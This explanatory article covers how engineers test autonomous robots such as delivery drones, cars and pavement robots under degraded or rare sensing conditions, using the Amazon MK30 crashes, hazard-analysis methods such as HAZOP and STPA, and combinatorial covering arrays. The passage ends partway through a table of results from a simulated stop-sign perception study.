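# Testing autonomous robots in rare and degraded conditions

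## What degraded-condition testing is

Degraded-condition testing checks how an autonomous robot behaves when its information about the world is missing or unreliable. It applies to robots such as self-driving cars, delivery drones, pavement robots and four-legged inspection machines. The cause may be a dead sensor, lost satellite positioning, heavy snow, low sun or a crowd that blocks the robot's view. Engineers test these conditions separately from everyday performance because a fleet can run for thousands of hours without meeting any of them, and those hours provide little evidence of how the robots would handle one.

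Two crashes on 16 December 2024 show the problem on a small scale. Amazon was flying its MK30 delivery drone, which has six propellers and carries parcels of up to five pounds, at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, one drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back towards its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). In both cases the onboard software had wrongly registered a landing.

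Bloomberg, citing documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, attributed the false landings to bad readings from lidar, a laser range sensor. It reported that light rain was falling and that a recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) says the update raised the lidar's sensitivity. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. In the copy of the record at RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the probable cause is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of lidar or rain. The same record lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), a category based on visibility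 and distance from cloud that can include light rain. All the accounts agree on the update and the false altitude.

A second dispute concerned hardware. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, carried a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs under the body that push in on touchdown. Its software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them. Amazon called the reporting misleading, and its spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

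The critics seem to be right on this narrow point: at 217 feet both prongs would have hung free and outvoted a bad lidar reading two to one. That does not make the MK30 the less safe aircraft overall. But Amazon's repair again prevents one bad lidar reading from causing a crash, this time by using several sensor inputs.

Amazon had tested the MK30 for rain. In a 2024 account of the drone's development, Amazon said that its engineers submerged spinning motors in water and sprayed the aircraft from different angles and at different pressures. It also claimed that no single point of failure could cause a loss of control. As Amazon describes them, the water tests checked whether a wet drone keeps flying, not how falling drops affect a laser's height measurement. A later software change can also invalidate an earlier pass. A month after the crashes, in a statement that DRONELIFE (2025) carried,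 Amazon still described the MK30 as designed to "safely respond to unknown events in a known way".

### How one bad reading travels

Most autonomous robots work through a chain of five steps, many times a second. Sensing produces raw measurements, such as pixel brightnesses or laser echo times. Perception turns these into a description of the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is eight metres ahead or the ground is 60 metres below. Localization estimates where the robot is and which way it faces. Planning picks the next action or path, and control converts it into commands for motors, steering or brakes.

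*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a chain of programs in a restaurant robot. One program publishes laser scans. A localization program combines them with odometry (distance estimated from wheel rotation) to keep a running estimate of the robot's position, which the navigation program uses to avoid obstacles. If that estimate is wrong, the navigation program can work correctly and still drive the robot into a table.

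The MK30 crashes fit this pattern. According to Bloomberg, a false lidar reading made the altitude estimate wrong, so the software proceeded as if the drone had landed and stopped the motors. Every step after the lidar reading may have worked as written. A test of the motor controller alone would have passed, since a drone on the ground should stop its propellers when commanded to. A later check against the drone's other instruments might have prevented the crashes, because a sudden drop from 66 metres to zero should come with a violent acceleration, and those instruments would have measured none.

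### The sensors and what defeats them

A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels, each of which converts brightness into a number. The image has colour and enough detail to read a sign, but it doesn't measure distance directly, so software must estimate distance from a second camera, motion or learned cues. Cameras work poorly in darkness and in too much light. Low sun can saturate the pixels and turn the area around the glare white, and the exposure may take a moment to adjust when the robot enters or leaves a tunnel. Fog reduces contrast, and a single drop on the lens can blur an object until it is no longer visible.

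Most lidars fire short pulses of laser light and time the echo. Distance is the speed of light multiplied by the echo time, divided by two. From 66 metres up, an echo from the ground takes about 440 nanoseconds. A raindrop one metre below the sensor returns a much weaker echo after about 7 nanoseconds, and software that accepts weak echoes can mistake the drop for the ground. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the MK30 crashes, because Amazon declined to describe how the drone's altitude sensing works. Fog, snow, dust and road spray also produce false echoes and weaken the true one. Glass lets the beam through, and still water can reflect it away from the sensor.

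Radar also uses echoes, but of radio waves, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives an object's speed towards or away from the sensor. The waves of a typical car radar are about four millimetres long, thousands of times longer than lidar's, so fog and dust barely affect them. But radar has a coarser picture, so it may merge two neighbouring objects into one, and reflections between metal surfaces make it detect objects that aren't there. If the software filters out stationary objects, it can discard a stopped car along with signs and bridges. Wet snow caked on the sensor's cover can block the radar.

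A satellite receiver picks up timed signals from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. A timing error of one nanosecond in a signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 centimetres. The signals are very faint when they arrive. Roofs block them, tall buildings reflect them along longer paths, and a cheap transmitter can drown them out. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) lists a June 2024 case in which a drone filming inside a building lost its GPS position, drifted into a wall and fell on a film extra, causing a minor injury.

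An inertial unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds these up over time to get speed, heading and position. The unit uses no outside signal, so rain and tunnels make no difference, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute. Vibration can also cause failures. The NTSB traced a June 2019 accident of the Aurora PAV, an aircraft with eight lift motors, to vibration that exceeded the accelerations its engineers had used to set a ground-sensing threshold. The autopilot switched to "ground" mode in the air and slowed the rotors.

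### What "learned" means

Programmers wrote the rules for older perception software, whereas learned perception is trained from examples. Engineers collect a large set of labelled examples and run a procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. Amazon's MK30 uses algorithms trained this way to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft.

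Reading the code of such a system reveals little about the mistakes it will make. The code is a series of multiplications and additions that is much the same whether the network labels dogs or lorries. The behaviour depends on the weights, where an engineer usually won't find a single number that stands for "pedestrian" or "rain". Past accuracy is a decent guide to how the network will perform on images that resemble its training examples. But nothing in training constrained its output on unfamiliar images, such as a person carrying a mattress or a street seen through a smeared lens. The network still computes an answer for these, sometimes with a high confidence score, so engineers have to look for errors by experiment. However, no account of the December crashes identifies a learned component as the cause, and ordinary software also has edge cases.

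### Conditions, faults and two safety standards

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather, light and traffic, for which a robot's makers designed it. Amazon developed its MK30 drone to fly in light rain because a drone that can do so reaches more customers.

An *edge case* is a rare situation that requires behaviour the robot doesn't use in normal operation. A thin cable over a back garden is one example. Amazon says its MK30 delivery drone can detect and avoid obstacles as thin as a clothesline, but FLYING reported that one clipped an internet cable while climbing after a delivery in Waco, Texas. Another later hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit and came down on a garage. Whether a situation counts as rare depends on the size of the fleet. Amazon says its drones now deliver nearly 6,000 packages a day, according to Mint's *FAA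 launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At one package per flight, a situation that arises once in 100,000 flights would occur about every 17 days.

A *degraded condition* is one in which a sensor, a positioning source or the surroundings give the robot worse information than its designers assumed it would have. The cause may be a *fault* or a *triggering condition*. A fault is something broken or wrong inside the system, such as a patch of dead pixels, a sensor mount knocked out of position or a coding error. A triggering condition is an outside circumstance, such as low sun or spray, that makes a system with no faults behave unsafely.

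The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions and for systems that fall short even when nothing is broken. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Engineers using it ask what happens if a function of the vehicle's electronics fails, rate the danger by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could still avert the harm, and then apply safeguards to match. The method assumes that the function is safe when it works as specified. That is a fair assumption for a steering motor, but not for a camera that loses a pedestrian in low sun, because every part is in order and there is no malfunction to detect. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. Engineers using it look for where a system that works as built still falls short, and which triggering conditions expose the weakness.

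Neither standard was written for drones, but the dispute over rain at Pendleton is partly about which side of the line the crashes fall on. If rain was falling, a working lidar picked up echoes from raindrops, and the right test was to install the new software and spray the sensor with water. If the air was dry, the update was faulty, and a test flight in fine weather could have exposed it. Some cases fall on both sides of the line. The drone maker Freefly Systems warned in *SB007 Alta X* (2023) that satellite receivers on its Alta X had dropped from more than 30 satellites to none for a few seconds, with no earlier sign of trouble. Its follow-up, *SB008 Alta X* (2024), attributed this to "environmental and geomagnetic factors" that probably triggered a bug in the receiver's software. On that explanation, the receiver would not have lost its position without both the outside factors and the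 bug.

### Four places to test

Testing on recorded data is the cheapest method. Engineers replay sensor logs through the software, with exactly the same input each time, and can compare an old version with a new one overnight. They can also corrupt the logs on purpose, a technique known as fault injection. But the recorded data doesn't change in response to the software's commands. If the updated MK30 software ordered the propellers off during a replay, the log would still show the drone flying. Replay can therefore expose the bad altitude reading but not its consequences, and it covers only conditions that somebody has recorded or can fake convincingly.

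In closed-loop simulation, the robot's actions change what its virtual sensors measure next. Engineers can control the weather, the timing and the other traffic without anyone getting hurt. Of the 59 papers on test environments that Chur and colleagues counted, 43 concerned simulation and 13 the real world. Simulation is less realistic than physical testing because real friction, bending of materials and sensor noise all differ from the model. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the physical world. It can hide a real failure or produce one that wouldn't happen outside the simulator. For example, a simulator that draws rain on the camera image but leaves it out of the lidar model would not reveal that a lidar altimeter is sensitive to rain.

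Tests in a chamber or on a closed track expose real sensors to artificial conditions. Engineers can set the density of the fog or the rate of the rain, repeat the run and change one thing at a time, but they lose variety and scale. Nozzles do not reproduce the drop sizes and speeds of natural rain, and few chambers are long enough for a car at motorway speed. Amazon's water tests are of this kind, as are the MK30's early flights on a tether and in a cage.

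Supervised field operation tests the whole robot in real surroundings, with people ready to step in or with nobody underneath. Testers can't control the weather or repeat a particular gust. By the time of its launch, Amazon's MK30 had made more than 6,300 test flights over 1,070 hours, about ten minutes each. Amazon also stages problems during testing, such as fog or a blocked landing zone, according to FLYING. The December crashes happened on a closed range during trials of the new software. In one sense the test worked, because it exposed the defect without injuring anyone, although two aircraft were lost. Flights in one place can still miss conditions that are common in another. Amazon learned that dust could interfere with the MK30's altitude sensors only after it had begun flying in the Arizona desert, and it stopped deliveries in January 2025 to change the software.

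## How engineers list the conditions to test

Dust is common in the Arizona desert, so a written list of local conditions could have alerted Amazon's engineers to it before the first delivery there. Engineers build such lists by describing the places where the robot will work, asking how its signals or commands could go wrong, starting from known weaknesses of its sensors, or searching test-drive records for problems. Each method turns up conditions that the others tend to miss.

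An imaginary pavement delivery robot illustrates the differences. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its forward camera sits half a metre above the ground and feeds a learned detector, which passes the positions and types of people and obstacles to the planner.

### Describing where the robot will work

The usual starting point is an ODD taxonomy, a tree of headings that engineers fill in for their own robot. For road vehicles the reference is ISO 34503, in which the standards body ISO (2023) sets requirements for the tree and for the format of the finished description. The three main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements. Under scenery, ISO has further headings such as zones and drivable area. An extract for the delivery robot might look like this:

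| Branch | Entries for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Pavements at least 1.2 m wide, slopes up to 8%, dropped kerbs, side-road crossings, street trees |
| Environment | Daylight and street-lit night, dry to moderate rain, no lying snow |
| Moving elements | Pedestrians, wheelchair users, dogs, bicycles, cars at side roads and driveways |

Engineers turn the description into tests by taking the values in each row, especially those at the limits, such as the narrowest pavement, the steepest slope and the heaviest permitted rain. They should also test slightly beyond the limits, because snow can begin to settle halfway through a delivery, and the robot then has to detect that it has left its ODD.

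Another team or a regulator can check the resulting list row by row, but the list is only as detailed as its headings. The extract has an entry for pedestrians but none for what they wear. It describes only the world around the robot, so it leaves out faults inside the robot, such as a failing cable. ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles, so a pavement robot needs extra headings, such as café tables and dog leads.

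### Asking how each signal could go wrong

Engineers in the chemical industry developed another approach, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in the 1970s. A team combines one part of a plant, one of its properties and a guideword from a fixed list, and asks what the combination would mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses the standard term for the result, a *deviation* from what the designers intended. For each deviation that makes sense, the team lists possible causes and consequences, and any existing safeguards.

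Engineers have to adapt the chemical industry's guidewords somewhat before using them for robots. SHARD, an adaptation software engineers made in the 1990s, applies guidewords to the data that pass between functions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) still uses SHARD, but widens its guideword "value" from wrong data to wrong physical output, such as excessive force.

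For cameras with learned perception, Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, went back to the original guidewords. "No" means that the detector misses something relevant, "late" that it identifies an object later than safety requires, and "other than" that it gives the wrong label. Their example of a wrong label is a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for objects that appear and disappear between images or keep changing type. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, and it discarded the record of her movement each time.

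Here are four of the guidewords applied to the delivery robot's forward camera, with "no" and "less" covering both the image and what the detector makes of it:

| Guideword | Deviation | Test condition | What the taxonomy alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No new images arrive | Freeze the feed on an empty pavement, then move a dummy into the robot's path | The frozen feed |
| No | The detector misses a person in a clear image | Stand a dummy half behind a tree | One hiding the other |
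| Less | Too little light | Run the route at night under street lamps | Nothing |
| Less | Too little contrast | Put a dummy in a dark coat against wet asphalt | The coat |
| Less | Part of the view is missing | Smear mud over the lower third of the lens | The mud |
| Late | Images arrive late | Delay the feed while a dummy moves out of a doorway 1.5 m ahead | The delay |
| Other than | A person gets the label of an object | Place a crouching dummy beside a row of bin bags | The posture and the bags |

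The taxonomy produces one of the seven conditions in full. For three others (the tree, the coat and the crouching person), it includes some of the elements but gives no reason to combine them. It has no heading for the frozen feed, the mud or the delay. Engineers could add headings for clothing and posture, but they would first need a reason to think of them, which the guidewords provide.

Engineers also have to turn a guideword into a number before they can test it. Suppose the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It then needs 0.75 metres to stop from full speed, plus the 0.3 metres it travels during a normal processing time of 0.2 seconds. That total of 1.05 metres leaves 0.45 metres to spare before the dummy in the doorway. The robot covers 0.45 metres in 0.3 seconds at full speed, so any extra delay longer than that ends in a collision. A sensible test would therefore try extra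 delays shorter and longer than 0.3 seconds.

The camera worksheet, too, will always miss some conditions, such as the 8% slope and the narrow pavement, because the robot can tip off a kerb there even when the camera's images are perfect. HAZOP also assumes that hazards begin with a deviation from the design intent, and Molloy and McDermid point out that developers don't write out that intent in full for a learned detector.

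### A checklist for computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guidewords to computer vision in general. They followed information from the light source, through the air or other medium, to the objects, the lens, the sensor electronics and the algorithm. They described these stages with 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a light source, and tried 17 guidewords on each, for a total of 884 combinations. At least three of them analysed each stage independently and then compared results. Some combinations yielded nothing and others yielded several entries, and the final list had 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

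Some entries are not obvious from a heading like "weather". In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, applying "no" to the number of light sources leads to a sensor that receives no light but still sends the software its own thermal noise as a signal. Applying "more" leads to the expected overexposure but also to a scene with too few shadows for algorithms that rely on them.

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check existing test data. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries were relevant to stereo vision, in which software uses images from two cameras to work out distance. Three popular collections of test images contained 34, 57 and 76 of these hazards, or 12, 20 and 26 per cent. KITTI, which contains images of real streets, had the most. All three lacked many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium the light passes through or the sensor itself.

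The hazards made the images harder for stereo algorithms. The team marked the affected areas and ran six algorithms on all three collections. Error rates in the marked areas were between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole image, while error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were close to those for the whole image. The KITTI figures are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed in the marked areas. The team could measure only hazards that someone had already photographed, so most of the 289 were untested.

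### Starting from commands and known weaknesses

Accidents can also happen when every sensor works, so system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from commands. Engineers draw a diagram showing everything that controls the robot, such as its planner and a remote operator, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it for too long. Then they work out what could cause each dangerous case.

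Stopping is nearly always safe for the delivery robot on a pavement, but in the middle of a side road it leaves the robot in front of cars. Steam rising from a drain cover halfway across is therefore a condition to test, because the detector may mistake it for an obstacle and stop the robot there. Another is a remote operator's "go" command that arrives after the traffic light has changed. Engineers would not have found this second condition by using the camera worksheet.

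STPA's weak point is its last step, in which experts go from a missing brake command to particular scenarios. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund written in collaboration with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) notes that a car can fail to brake in countless scenarios. She argues that STPA gives experts little help in finding particular ones, so they brainstorm a few that resemble each other. Zhu was proposing a rival method and did not measure the difference between the two. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for a whole vehicle but prefer guidewords for sensor data.

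ISO 21448 covers systems that perform inadequately even though nothing is broken. To find triggering conditions under this standard, engineers can start with a known weakness and look for conditions in the ODD that would expose it, or start with a condition in the ODD and look for weaknesses it would expose. For example, if the delivery robot's detector was trained mostly on upright adults, engineers starting from that weakness would list the crouching person by the bin bags and a toddler on a scooter. They would not list the frozen feed as a triggering condition because it is a fault.

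Zhu describes one of the standard's worked examples, a tree of causes. It traces sudden braking to the software wrongly classifying an object as an obstacle, and traces that error to a low branch over the road. She complains that such a tree is useful for recording a triggering condition but of little help in finding one. She says the standard explicitly recommends STPA for finding them.

ISO 34502, another standard on test scenarios for automated vehicles, sorts disturbances into those affecting perception, traffic and vehicle control. Engineers then trace each perception disturbance to the sensor and its mounting (mud on the lens), the space between sensor and object (low sun), or the object itself (a dark coat). Because these categories follow the physics of each sensor, whole groups of optical problems are hard to overlook. The method helps less with errors of interpretation, such as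 failing to recognize a crouching person in a clear image.

Zhu's own method combines several of these ideas. Experts take a recorded driving scenario, list the manoeuvres that the car should make, and use guidewords to turn each into a dangerous one, so that "keep velocity" becomes "halt". They then fill in a grid with the things in the scene as rows and the car's functions, from sensing to action, as columns. For each cell, they ask whether that thing could disrupt that function and cause the dangerous manoeuvre. For a car that halts needlessly while passing a cyclist, the entries include a bicycle touching a roadside rack, because the software may fail to distinguish the two, and a hand gesture that the planner interprets as a sign that the cyclist is about to pull out.

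In 2022, sixteen developers and test engineers applied the method to ten scenarios in four workshops of two and a half hours each. The scenarios were chosen from 192 minutes of video of a manual drive in Hamburg. The resulting catalogue holds 122 conditions, most of them related to sensing, and only 15 came up in more than one scenario. Zhu takes this small overlap as a sign that the method identifies conditions specific to each scenario. The small overlap also suggests that an eleventh scenario would have added more new entries, so the catalogue was probably far from complete.

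### Mining test drives

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the condition, but test drives can also reveal conditions that engineers didn't anticipate. Engineers find these mainly by examining disengagements, when the automated system gives up control or a safety driver takes over. They also examine near misses.

Zhu built a program that turns disengagements into simulator tests, using data from a fleet of Volkswagen prototypes in Hamburg. It cuts out the five seconds before and after each disengagement. The log for those ten seconds lists every object that the car's perception reported, often more than a hundred, including phantoms and vehicles that change size from one moment to the next. The program then works in stages:

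- It settles each object's size and type, relying on the moments when the sensors had the best view of it.
- It keeps the objects that could affect the car's manoeuvre, given their lane, speed and distance. It also keeps the vehicle directly behind, which might hit a car that brakes hard.
- It deletes phantoms, which it recognises by signs such as a very short life, an absurd change of speed or a collision with other objects.
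- It joins up the tracks of objects that vanished and came back under a new number, and writes the result to a file that a simulator can run.

The program cut 1,154 logged objects to 71 on ten snippets that Zhu had set aside for validation. It kept all 50 objects that human annotators considered relevant and removed all 22 that they had marked as phantoms. That is a good result, but the sample is small, and only one snippet contained a broken track to repair. Zhu could not check whether the car would fail again in the rebuilt scenarios because she did not have the software from the road trials.

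The cleaning is a problem for studying degraded sensing because the rebuilt scenario can lose the perception error. If the car never detected a cyclist, the cyclist is not in the log, and the rebuilt scenario is an empty road. If the car braked for a phantom object, the program has deleted that object. Zhu suggests that engineers look at planning when the car fails again in the cleaned scenario, and at perception when it drives well. They still have to find the actual condition by hand from the raw sensor recordings. They also have to discard disengagements caused by a crashed computer or an overcautious safety driver.

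The delivery robot's equivalent would be a log of each time a remote operator took over. A cluster of takeovers outside one shop might lead engineers to a mirrored door, where the reflection of a pedestrian behind the robot looks to its software like a person approaching from the front. The robot's taxonomy extract and camera worksheet don't include that door, but the general checklist by Zendel and colleagues has an entry for a nearby reflective object whose reflection the software mistakes for a real scene.

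### Which method finds more

Zhu's thesis contains a rough comparison of the full procedure with the grid alone. In the fourth workshop, six experts used the full procedure on a single scenario and found 20 conditions in a session scheduled for 100 minutes. The same six then used only the grid, without any scenario, and found 43 in a session scheduled for 20 minutes.

This is only weak evidence for brainstorming. The experts were still learning the procedure during the first session and had practice by the second. Using one scenario also limited the conditions they could find, and a raw count doesn't show how many of those conditions would make a car fail. Still, one participant complained of a "big overhead" before any conditions appeared and would have preferred to brainstorm first and narrow down later.

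The effect of the analysts is just as hard to isolate. The first three workshops covered three scenarios each and produced 31, 26 and 42 conditions. The analysts presumably account for some of that spread, but the scenarios also differed, the third group had an extra member, and Zhu refined the method between sessions. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) says that a HAZOP's success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together. It also warns that the number of combinations grows very rapidly when analysts consider too many deviations.

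A large language model could fill in such grids in minutes, since the inputs (an ODD description, a signal, a guideword) are all text. Two figures would measure the quality of its proposals. The hit rate is the share of conditions known to matter that the model proposes, and the error rate is the share of its proposals that are impossible or irrelevant. Zhu's 122 conditions could serve as the reference list for the hit rate, provided that the model had not seen them in training, but a perfect score would show only that the model had matched the sixteen people in the workshops. Measuring the error rate requires expert reviewers or actual tests, because a proposal that is missing from the list may still be a condition that matters.

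### The limits of imagination

A persistent objection to all these lists is that they are limited to what engineers could imagine. Mining only partly avoids this problem, because it finds only what has already happened to a fleet. Chur and colleagues say that deriving corner cases systematically is still an unsolved problem in robot testing, because robots work in such variable surroundings. Zhu concedes that nobody can prove a list complete for an open world, and proposes aiming for a reasonably low residual risk instead.

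The objection is correct, especially for the most systematic methods. A team that has worked through all 884 combinations in the CV-HAZOP grid will still have missed any hazard that fits none of its 52 parameters, and nothing in the grid will reveal the gap.

The usual reply is that engineers can keep adding to a list. Zendel and colleagues said in 2015 that their list was not final, and they invited others to add hazards, including any found in operation. In *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, Murschitz (2018) put the list at about 1,500 entries, over 50% more than in 2015. That total doesn't separate hazards found in operation from those added through further desk work, so it doesn't show whether operation contributed to the growth.

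To update a list well, engineers need to record each incident and also look for related conditions that the list is missing. When the mirrored door turns up in the delivery robot's logs, they can ask which heading should have led them to it, add "reflective surfaces" under scenery, and apply the guidewords to the new heading. This adds polished shop fronts and puddles to the list before they cause any trouble. But somebody has to notice the incident, and the update comes too late for the first robot to meet the condition. Learning this way may be acceptable for a light machine at walking pace, but it is much less acceptable for a drone above a garden or a car on a motorway, where the first encounter can be fatal.

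## From a long list to a workable test suite

Conditions can occur together, which a list of single conditions doesn't show. The delivery robot may meet rain, darkness and mud on its lens at once. To plan tests for these combinations, engineers treat each condition as a *factor* and divide it into *levels*. The factor "rain", for example, might have the levels dry, light, moderate and heavy. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten factors with four levels each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and running them all at ten minutes per test would take about 20 years of non-stop work.

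### Covering every pair

A more modest target is to test every pair of values at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, such as rain and lens dirt. Each factor has four values, so each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a muddy lens. That makes 720 pairs of values in total. One test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of these pairs, which means a suite needs at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests to cover them all. Testing every triple of values would mean covering 7,680 triples, because there are 120 groups of three factors with 64 triples each.

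Engineers measure how far a suite has got by its *t-way coverage*, where *t* is the size of the groups. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as a proportion:

t-way coverage = (valid combinations of *t* values that appear in at least one test) ÷ (all valid combinations of *t* values)

With *k* factors of *v* levels each and no impossible combinations, the denominator is C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. Each test of the ten factors covers 45 of the 720 possible pairs of levels, so twelve tests can achieve pairwise coverage of at most 12 × 45 ÷ 720, or 75 per cent.

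A *covering array* is a set of tests with a t-way coverage of 100 per cent. One way to build it is the IPOG algorithm, which the US standards institute NIST includes among its key papers on this kind of testing. It adds one factor at a time. Suppose that the delivery robot's engineers have four factors with three levels each:

1. They write down every combination of the first two factors, light and rain, which gives nine tests.
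2. They add the lens to each test, choosing the lens state that covers the most pairs still missing.
3. If some pairs are still missing at the end of the column, they add tests for those.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the fourth factor, the person in the robot's path.

With good choices, the engineers need no extra tests at all. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints a nine-test array of this size, and with the robot's conditions filled in it looks like this:

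| Test | Light | Rain | Lens | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight | Dry | Clean | Upright |
| 2 | Dusk | Light | Droplets | Upright |
| 3 | Night | Moderate | Mud | Upright |
| 4 | Daylight | Light | Mud | Crouching |
| 5 | Dusk | Moderate | Clean | Crouching |
| 6 | Night | Dry | Droplets | Crouching |
| 7 | Daylight | Moderate | Droplets | Half hidden |
| 8 | Dusk | Dry | Mud | Half hidden |
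| 9 | Night | Light | Clean | Half hidden |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one row, so nine tests cover every pair found in the full set of 81. But they cover only a third of the triples. No test includes a crouching person at night in moderate rain, so if the detector fails only when all three occur together, the suite will miss the failure.

Test 5 shows why the formula counts only valid combinations. It pairs moderate rain with a clean lens, and if a lens can't stay clean in that rain, the engineers should remove the pair from the count and drop the test. But test 5 was also the only test to cover several other pairs, including dusk with a crouching person, so they now need two tests to replace it. Both have a crouching person at dusk, one in moderate rain with droplets on the lens and the other in dry conditions with a clean lens.

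Sixteen tests are too few to cover every pair of values for ten factors at four levels. Each pair would have to appear exactly once, so each value would appear in four tests. Any one test would then share its rain level with three others, its lens state with three others, and so on for all ten factors. These 30 tests would all have to be different, because two tests that agreed on two factors would repeat a pair, but there are only 15 other tests. Since each factor requires three of those 15, 16 tests can cover at most five factors.

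*Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a range of 19 to 24 for the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair with ten factors. The smallest array known at the time had 24 tests, and later searches may have found a smaller one. Covering every triple takes between 76 and 112 tests. At ten minutes each, 24 tests take four hours and 112 take just under 19 hours.

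### Whether failures involve few factors

A pairwise suite of 24 tests leaves out more than 99.99 per cent of the possible combinations. That is acceptable only if most failures depend on the values of just one or two parameters. There is decent evidence of this for conventional software. NIST calls it the "interaction rule": one or two parameters caused most of the failures in the applications it examined, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Its main reference is a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo of a large distributed database. Kacker and Kuhn write in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody has reported a failure that needed more than six parameters.

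The evidence is limited even for ordinary software. An older NIST page describes the data from six studies as "certainly not conclusive", and in one of them the researchers had planted the errors themselves. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that pairwise tests could find anywhere from 50 to 97 per cent of faults. It also cites a fault from NIST's review of medical-device recalls that appeared only when four values coincided, one of them 31 elapsed days.

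Several researchers have applied the method to learned perception. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites a finding that tests of two- to four-way combinations expose over 90 per cent of software failures. It argues that covering arrays suit neural-network object detectors because these also have far too many input combinations to test them all. That is a good reason to test only a subset, but it doesn't establish that covering arrays find most of a network's failures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that earlier uses of combinatorial coverage in deep learning have drawn criticism.

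There is also reason to doubt that the rule transfers to perception. Kacker and Kuhn attribute the pattern to the branch conditions in program code, which determine what a program does when certain values hold. Programmers rarely write a condition with five parts. A neural network has no branch for "dark and raining". Darkness, rain and mud all alter the same pixels, so several mild effects might combine to make the network miss a pedestrian. The rule may still hold for perception, since one severe condition is often enough to hide an object, but this remains an assumption until somebody counts the factors behind a large set of perception failures.

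### A stop sign in 972 scenarios

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) come close to providing such a count in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drove a virtual car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a heavily camouflaged sign. They ran all 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios, plus another 1,056 with harsher weather, more obstacles, and signs with graffiti, patches or altered colours.

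Five trained object detectors examined the camera images, and the team averaged their confidence that a stop sign was there. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and had to stay there. Many scenarios passed comfortably. These are some of the cases that the team describes in detail:

| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
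|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Dusk with full cloud, heaviest rain and fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

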